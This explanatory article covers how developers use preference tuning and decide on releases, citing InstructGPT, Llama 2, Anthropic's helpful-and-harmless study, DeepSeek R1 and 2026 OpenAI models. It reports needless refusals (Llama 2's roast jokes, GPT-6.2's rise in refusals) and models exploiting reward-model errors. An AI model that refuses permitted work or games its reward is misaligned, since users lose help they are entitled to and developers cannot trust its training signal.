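# Why AI developers keep preference tuning in their released models, and how they decide on a release

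## What preference tuning is and where it comes before a release

Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model. People or another AI model judge which of several answers to the same request is better, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the better ones. Nearly every flagship chatbot goes through this stage before release. The developer has to decide whether to release a tuned model, what the tuning should reward, how to test the result, who can approve the release, and when to hold back or withdraw the model. Revenue, reputation and safety affect each of these decisions and sometimes conflict.

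### A base model and an assistant

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In the first large training run, the developer uses a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, to make these predictions accurate. This run produces a base model.

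A base model continues a text rather than answering it. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gave two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, wrote "George W. Bush" and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and other topics. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both responses contained the fact, but only Tülu's was usable as an answer without editing.

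The difference between a base model and a tuned one is greater when the text is a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a January 2022 post, gives an example in which a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, responded with four more requests like it, including one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, the tuned version, began telling the story of people going to the moon. GPT-3 was trained only to predict what text comes next, and more requests are a plausible continuation on a page of exercises. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished predicting words from doing the user's task in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A skilled user can get a base model to do many tasks by wording the prompt carefully, but most customers will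 not do that work.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into the released one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe for InstructGPT, and later recipes mostly extend it.

Its first step is supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test and had them write the answers they would want to see. The roughly 13,000 prompts came partly from the contractors and partly from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The model is still trained to predict the next token, as in the first run, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers, and the model learns that pattern.

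Each example in this kind of fine-tuning gives the model one answer to imitate, but no information about which other answers would have been worse. Someone also has to write every answer, and Lambert points out that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### Collecting comparisons

In the second step, the model writes answers and people judge them. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Other projects show the judge two answers and a scale. A common scale has five points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Early work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used eight points, which rules out ties. Whatever the scale, the reward model often learns only which answer won. Even if both answers contain errors, the model can still learn from the judge's choice of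 the less bad one.

Most developers buy these judgements. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor follows long instructions with many corner cases and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. Developers cannot collect judgements years ahead, because models write differently and the answers being compared should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Developers also collect reactions from users of their chat products, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two answers side by side. Some companies train on these reactions, and others use them only to compare versions.

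The people who judge a model's outputs set the standard it is tuned to. Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

### The reward model

Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people could read, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the judges would prefer. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer.

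The step from "A beat B" to a number rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. Every answer has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their scores differ by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), so the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of comparisons. With a difference of 2, it wins about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself.

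Training adjusts the reward model so that its score gaps fit the recorded judgements. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. The loss is 0.31 if the winner scored 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored 1 point below, which leads to a larger correction.

The formula works well in practice, but its justification is weaker than its popularity suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it remains unclear why a model made for matches between players should suit answers, particularly when each answer is compared with so few others. The formula also loses information about how much judges agree. A 73% win rate may mean that every judge leans slightly towards A, or that 73 judges in 100 firmly prefer A and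 the other 27 firmly prefer B. The reward model gives the same gap between the two answers' scores in both cases.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

In the last step the fine-tuned model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, without any human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective, which Lambert gives in slightly different notation, is

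$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
- $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training looks for the $\pi$ that makes the whole expression as large as possible.
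- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this step started.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from that copy. It is the average, over answers that $\pi$ writes, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two agree and grows when $\pi$ often writes things that the copy would hardly ever write.
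- $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses, the price of drift.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences. It is reliable on answers like those the judges saw, but a model trained to maximize the score without the penalty will find odd answers that score well and that nobody would like. The ideal $\pi$ for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and one has a reward one point higher. The higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, 7.4 times as likely with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. Real training only approximates this solution, but with a low $\beta$ it relies heavily on the reward model.

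Together, these steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers repeat them, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's responses and training again. Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2.

### Where the method came from

Paul Christiano and colleagues developed RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, where a person can recognise good behaviour more easily than write a formula for it. Researchers then applied it to language, first to continue texts in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the tasks customers were giving GPT-3, and in January 2022 OpenAI made the resulting InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. ChatGPT, released that November, made the method widely known.

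### Direct preference optimisation, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Many people now say "RLHF" for post-training in general. Several methods hide behind the word.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The exact solution above can be rearranged to show that the reward gap between two answers equals $\beta$ times the difference in how much more likely each has become since tuning began. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the language model learn directly from the pairs, without scoring new answers during training. DPO is far simpler to run, but Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better.

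In AI feedback, a language model, rather than a contractor, compares the answers. The developer can use its judgements to train a reward model or in DPO. This saves a great deal of money and time. The developers of the newest models do not publish the balance between human and AI judgements, so it is unknown how far those models rely on AI feedback.

Training with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of preference comparisons. The program checks whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests, and the model learns by reinforcement from the result.

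Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which answer is better. It includes RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback, but not supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In a borderline case, a developer pairs a correct solution with a wrong one and trains on the pair as if a judge had chosen between them. This is still preference tuning, even though a program made the choice.

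Current recipes combine these methods. Tülu 3, whose full recipe is public, was trained on about a million fine-tuning examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then a small run of roughly 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had a large run on verifiable rewards near the beginning and mixed in preference reward models at the end to refine it for general use. Lambert calculates that its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for the base model. Post-training has grown considerably since then. In 2026, several developers train specialist models for separate domains and then use all of them to teach a single final model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full recipes.

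### Three motives

A developer can have commercial, reputational and safety motives for tuning a model in a certain way or releasing it on a certain day. The commercial motive is to attract more customers and have them return more often and pay more. The reputational motive is to be seen well by the public, customers and regulators. The safety motive is to prevent harm, whether or not anyone would notice it.

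That last condition separates safety from reputation. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly wrong advice on the dose of a medicine, and the few people who fall ill never connect it with the chatbot. Sales don't fall and no newspaper reports it, so only the safety motive gives the company a reason to fix the fault. If the same chatbot insults a journalist, hardly anyone is harmed, but the reputational motive is strong. A company can also have all three motives for a single choice, as when it trains its model to answer the question about the moon landing truthfully and in words a child can follow.

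### From candidate to release

Post-training leaves the developer with many saved versions of a model. The way from there to the public differs between companies in its details and in the strictness of the checks, but the usual order is this:

1. The developer picks a release candidate, a version it is considering for release.
2. Staff and outside testers examine it for ability, for behaviour and for dangerous capabilities. For the last of these they may use a helpful-only model, an internal version trained to comply with requests and never to refuse harmful ones.
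3. The company may run an A/B test, in which some users get the candidate and others keep the old version, and compare their reactions.
4. The people with authority over the release decide whether the candidate has passed each release gate, a check it must pass before wider use.
5. The company releases the model, often to a small group first, and reports its tests in a document known as a system card.
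6. Staff watch the model in use and can restrict it or bring back the old version. What users say about it may go into the next round of tuning.

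## Whether to release a tuned model or a base model

A developer can sell access to a base model without tuning it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 from 2020, and customers built products on it. But people much prefer tuned models, and tuning costs little compared with the first training run. However, tuning also makes answers less varied, makes the model's probabilities less reliable and gives its writing a recognisable sameness. Developers of flagship models settled on tuning years ago. They still decide how much to tune, for which users, and whether to publish the base model as well.

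### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues ran the comparison that did most to settle whether to release a tuned model or a base model. They compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt of worked examples, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and versions after reinforcement learning. They tested each at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They made a serious attempt to help the base model with the worked examples. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best ones, and the team kept the set that the reward model scored highest.

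Contractors then judged the outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. At the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt in 71% (±4 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so this preference gave OpenAI a commercial reason to tune even if customers had been willing to write elaborate prompts.

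The test could have favoured InstructGPT because the judges had supplied the training data and the prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models. The researchers checked for both problems. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, and the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

OpenAI also tested whether other instruction training would have worked as well as InstructGPT's. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. InstructGPT beat the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and the T0 version in 79%. The academic collections lean towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of OpenAI's customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming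 made up about 57%. Much of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from training on the work that customers wanted done.

Tuning reduced fabrication as well as improving the model's manner. When asked to summarise a document or answer from it, InstructGPT added information that was not in the document 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took less than 2% as much computing as its initial training. The initial training used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning used 60. These figures don't include the contractors' pay.

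GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer base models were trained on far more text in which an assistant answers a request, so the study's 85% figure cannot show how a 2026 base model would compare with its tuned version. Developers today also compete with other tuned models, so their customers are not choosing between an assistant and a base model.

### The alignment tax

After tuning with plain RLHF, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the ability lost in making a model behave as intended. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the tax to be low because a high one would give people a reason to use more capable, unaligned models.

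Their remedy was to continue some of the original training during the reinforcement learning. They added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\text{RLHF objective} \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

$D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the text from the first training run, $\pi(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a passage $x$ from it, and $\gamma$ is a weight the developer chooses. If tuning makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, $\log \pi(x)$ falls and the extra term counteracts the change. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is plain RLHF.

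The mixture made the drops in score smaller on all the tests and lifted InstructGPT above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, while contractors liked the answers about as much as before. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on the second version of SQuAD and on translation. The team also tried a simpler fix, raising $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drift. This lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

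### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much stronger model in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of professional and school exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, which is not a meaningful difference. OpenAI did not compare the two on the free-response questions, where the ability to follow instructions would by itself have favoured the tuned model.

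The performance loss from tuning had almost disappeared on these exams, but tuning didn't improve the scores much either. It made GPT-4's knowledge easier to reach with a plain question but added little to it, so a developer that wants a model to know more needs another method.

Calibration did suffer. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right: of all the answers to which it gives a 70% probability, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure sorts $N$ answers into bins by probability and averages the mismatch:

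$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

ECE is the expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, and confidence is the average probability the model gave to all answers in the bin. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before tuning to 0.074 after it, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under one percentage point to more than seven.

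The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to expect this. The first training run pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. RLHF then multiplies them by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and reflects what judges like. Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% and the only alternative 40%, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal tuned model gives the first answer about 92%, although nobody has learned anything new about whether it is true.

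Most users of a chatbot never see these probabilities. The loss matters to a company whose software uses them, for instance to pass doubtful insurance claims to staff. Such a company can, at some cost, correct the probabilities using a sample of its own cases with known answers. A developer that earns most of its money from chat subscriptions has little commercial reason to make that correction for other companies.

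### Less variety and a common voice

A loss of variety matters most on the same open-ended requests that favoured InstructGPT. For example, someone who asks for ten café names does not want ten versions of one name.

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu, Chong and colleagues measured how varied a model's poems were after each stage of its training. They used Tülu 3, whose intermediate versions the Allen Institute had published. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8% and the version after direct preference optimisation 10.8%, where a higher percentage means less similar poems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, removed more than half of the variety before preference tuning began, and preference tuning roughly halved what remained. The base model's score somewhat overstates its useful variety, because a poem that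 wanders off its subject also counts as different.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss to the judges. Among answers of equal quality, people tend to prefer the more familiar text. Suppose this habit adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to an answer's reward, so that answers the starting model finds likely get a bonus of size $\alpha$. Putting that bonus into the ideal solution for RLHF gives

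$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward for quality alone. Take two equally good opening lines, one three times as likely as the other at the start. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, the exponent is 3 and the familiar line becomes 27 times as likely. Its share goes from 75% to 96% without being any better.

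Users can get some of the variety back by asking the tuned model for several answers and a probability for each. When the researchers did this, the model kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, compared with less than a quarter when they made an ordinary request.

Tuning can also make different users' writing more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had writers produce essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT, or without a model. Essays by different writers became significantly more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before, and the similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed. This is good evidence that tuning caused the similarity, though the models are now old.

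Newer models resemble one another too. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. The experiment can't show how much of this similarity comes from tuning, because the models also share much of their training text and some were trained on other models' outputs.

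Developers create part of this voice on purpose. In *Product, UX, and Model Character*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert describes character training, which uses ordinary post-training methods to shape the manner of a model's answers. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 to give the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Other habits are unintended. For example, InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that too many factors were involved to predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instruction to contractors to reward modesty about uncertain facts.

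### Reasoning models: R1-Zero and R1

InstructGPT and GPT-4 date from before developers used verifiable rewards to train models to reason at length. A developer who trains a model this way has a third option besides releasing the base model or the fully tuned one, which is to release the model after the training with verifiable rewards and skip further tuning. The closest public comparison is between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., 2025) describes both.

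DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without supervised examples or preference judgements. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format, but the reward did not depend on whether a person could use the text. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. However, its reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English, and it was weak at writing and general questions.

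For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuned on about 800,000 more examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. That round had 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400. The table shows selected scores in per cent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final round | R1 |
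|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (instructions that a program can check) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, AI judge) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests, AI judge) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Mathematics scores hardly changed in the final round, while AlpacaEval rose by about 25 points and ArenaHard by about 17. DeepSeek attributes these gains mainly to the general data and preference rewards. However, the reward model for helpfulness was trained on comparisons made by another DeepSeek model, and an AI model also scores the answers on both benchmarks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a closer fit to AI judges' preferences.

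Preference rewards also did little to stop the model from mixing languages. DeepSeek addressed that by training on readable examples and rewarding the model for the share of words in the right language, which a program can count. The language reward slightly lowered scores on reasoning tests, an alignment tax that DeepSeek accepted to make the output easier to read.

All the reinforcement learning for R1 took about 41,000 GPU hours, so the steps with preference rewards used less than 1.5% of the computing for the base model. DeepSeek kept this part short mainly to protect quality, because it found that further steps with the preference reward led the model to exploit the reward model's errors.

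### Why some developers publish base models

DeepSeek published the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the base model they were built on. Meta released Llama 3.1 in both base and tuned versions. A company that publishes weights gives up control over how others use them, and including a base model makes the release useful to more people. A hospital group or a translation firm can apply its own tuning without first having to undo someone else's choices about tone and refusals. Researchers need base models to measure what tuning does, and the results on Tülu 3's poems depended on Meta's release of one. The developer gains users, outside improvements and a reputation for openness.

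The commercial case for releasing a base model is different for a company that sells access and keeps its weights private. The company would have to run and support another product for the few customers willing to write elaborate prompts. A base model also hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and anything offensive it writes appears under the company's name. Competitors could use its outputs to study or copy the most expensive part of the work. Companies seldom explain these decisions, so outsiders can only infer how much each reason matters.

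A developer's choice between releasing a base model and a tuned one doesn't always depend on whether it publishes the weights. In 2023 OpenAI offered two base models through its API, davinci-002 and babbage-002, as replacements for the original GPT-3 models. When it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it released only tuned versions.

### Preference tuning in the flagships of 2026

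The amount of preference tuning in current flagship models is not public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in about one of its more than 70 pages, and has a separate section on "Alignment Values Training". In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic listed human feedback, training on written principles and training of selected character traits among its methods, but gave no amounts. Outsiders cannot calculate the share of preference tuning in either company's models from these documents.

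Even a full recipe would not yield one obvious number for preference tuning's share of training, because the share would differ by examples, computing time and effect on behaviour. Tülu 3's training used a hundred times as many preference pairs as prompts with verifiable rewards, but a model may write many long solutions to each of those prompts. In R1's training, preference rewards used a very small fraction of the computing and coincided with the largest late gains on general requests.

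The stated aims of recent updates suggest that judgements of quality still matter. In August 2026 OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol for conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026) lists goals including more focused answers, less unnecessary formatting, and useful corrections where simply agreeing would not help. A program can count headings, but it can't easily tell whether a heading was unnecessary or a correction useful, so a person or a model has to judge. OpenAI could still have taught part of this with supervised examples, so the aims are only indirect evidence of preference tuning.

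Lambert says such changes come late in training because post-training is faster and cheaper than the earlier stages. A company that wants a new feature or a better manner tries it in post-training first, and may move it into earlier stages if it works. He sees the present use of RLHF more as a way to improve performance than as a safety measure.

### GPT-6.2 Sol for work and for conversation

Developers no longer have to serve everyone with a single tuned model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (17 November 2026) presented two models for professional work, Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday tasks. OpenAI released them in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API, and tuned these versions to their own standards of a good answer. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to follow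 the templates that professionals supply for slides and spreadsheets, and described its writing as having "fewer generic takeaways and less filler".

Six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.2, a version of Sol for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT. It did not change the models in Work and Codex. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reported that the company had adjusted the new version for tasks such as reading a label in a photograph or comparing hotels by price and location.

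OpenAI had followed the same order with the previous generation. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Sol's release in Work and Codex on 22 September and in the chat tab on 7 October. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol was for chat only, because OpenAI had optimised it for everyday conversations. Separating the releases makes commercial sense because a programmer wants code that runs and a short account of the changes, while someone asking about a holiday may find the same style curt. Users had already found GPT-5 stiff, and OpenAI promoted its successor, GPT-5.1, as warmer, as Investing.com reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.1, aiming for ‘smarter, warmer’ conversations* (2025).

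The conversational version had mixed results on OpenAI's own tests. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reports that success on difficult instructions rose from 62.5% with GPT-6 to 78.1%, and the score for understanding images rose from 47.4% to 71.7%. Factual errors fell sharply on the kinds of request where users had previously flagged mistakes, but stayed about the same on other factual questions and in medicine, law and finance. The comparison is with the previous chat model, so these figures do not separate the effect of conversational tuning from that of a stronger underlying model.

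GPT-6.2 had a loss similar to an alignment tax, but in flexibility rather than exam scores. OpenAI gives its models default rules of behaviour, which users may legitimately ask them to depart from. GPT-6.2 complied with such requests in 48.6% of test cases, down from 60.6% for GPT-6. When asked to argue one side of a controversial question, it was more likely to add the other side's case unprompted. It also refused slightly more legitimate requests. OpenAI still released it to paying subscribers and kept GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in the menu, so subscribers who disliked the change could go back.

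## What tuning contributes to safety, and what it does not

Developers also use preference tuning to teach a model to decline dangerous requests. The method is the same as for helpfulness, but with different prompts and instructions to the judges. This tuning makes harmful answers much rarer, but it can make a model refuse harmless requests, and it cannot guarantee good behaviour. Some researchers doubt that it counts as safety work, and others think it did harm by making chatbots easier to sell.

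### A harmful answer or a needless refusal

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model family of that name, gives the example of a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up. A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Most people who ask about it probably want to understand a news story or check a suspicious offer, but a few may be planning a fraud, and the model receives the same words from all of them.

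If a model gives a fraudster practical help, other people can lose their savings. Needless refusals can also cause harm, because a worried investor who gets no answer may lose money too. A customer who gets a lecture in reply to a fair question has a reason to try a competitor. Either mistake can damage a company's reputation, but a harmful answer usually gets worse press, so a company worried mainly about its reputation may prefer a model that refuses too often.

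### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless study

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The team then trained the reward model to give that response the lower score. The first two rounds produced about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The team mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful"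 meant.

Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did significantly worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and one trained only on harmlessness did equally badly at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense because the detail that makes an answer to a would-be robber helpful, in the narrow sense, also makes it harmful.

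Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem for reward models, especially large ones. The team tested this by giving harmlessness more weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising the weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the conflict comes from models confusing the two, and it should shrink as models improve.

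The conflict came back during reinforcement learning. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, whereas a helpful answer takes more skill. The team's data collection made this worse because workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful response. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but had few examples of good replies later in difficult conversations. The team wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers choose the best response in future.

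The finished models were still very helpful and much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone. On standard language tests without worked examples, the two largest models also did better after tuning, while small models did worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without this training, because it would probably be harder to use as well as less safe. Developers of large models therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to include some harmlessness training.

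### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta tried to ease the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training a separate reward model for each. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own. In the safety data, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Meta left out pairs in which the judge preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

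The two models gave very different scores to some answers. Llama 2's explanation of Ponzi schemes received 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. When another user asked how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, the refusal received 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Meta combined the scores with a rule:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ carries a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

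Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $R_s$ the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. Meta tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. It also rescaled the result before using it as a reward.

If the Ponzi question had a safety tag, the explanation would score 0.21, and a refusal would probably score much higher. Without the tag, the explanation would score 0.98, because its safety score is above the threshold of 0.15. Whether training encouraged the explanation would therefore depend on whether someone had tagged the question beforehand. The threshold alone was weak protection. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

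The tuned model was far less likely to write something offensive. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, the largest model's share of toxic answers fell from 24.6% before tuning to 0.01% after. Meta also had more than 350 people try to provoke unsafe answers. Over several rounds with the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

For Llama 3, Meta moved to direct preference optimisation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the preference pairs included adversarial requests and borderline ones that look dangerous but are not. Meta judged the results by how often the model broke a safety policy and how often it refused a harmless prompt.

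### How often models refuse needlessly

Meta had seen the need for the second rate when it trained Llama 2. It held the number of helpfulness training examples at about 900,000 and increased the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The average helpfulness score stayed the same, but answers to some requests got worse.

One user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, an event where speakers make fun of the guest of honour. The model tuned on 1% of the safety data gave an insult and a caution. With 25%, it first refused and then offered milder jokes. With all the data, it refused and gave general advice about humour. From the first version to the last, the answer's safety score rose from 0.05 to 0.93 and its helpfulness score fell from 0.65 to 0.38.

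Even with all the safety data, Llama 2 needlessly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, or one in 2,000. At that rate, a service that received ten million ordinary requests a day would needlessly refuse about 5,000 of them. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline requests, such as one for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test prompts. Even if the average is low, needless refusals can be a serious problem for a smaller group of customers, such as nurses and crime novelists, who often use alarming words for ordinary reasons.

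Needless refusals still occur in newer models, and rose slightly from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a clearer effect in a controlled experiment on political persuasion with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests on this subject made it refuse harmful requests on other subjects too, but it also refused more harmless ones. Adding pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, to the training data made the model more precise, although it failed to refuse a few more of the harmful requests.

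### From workers' judgements to written policies

Human judgements of harm are expensive and inconsistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of the comparisons they checked. The work can also be distressing, and the team warned workers that they might see upsetting text.

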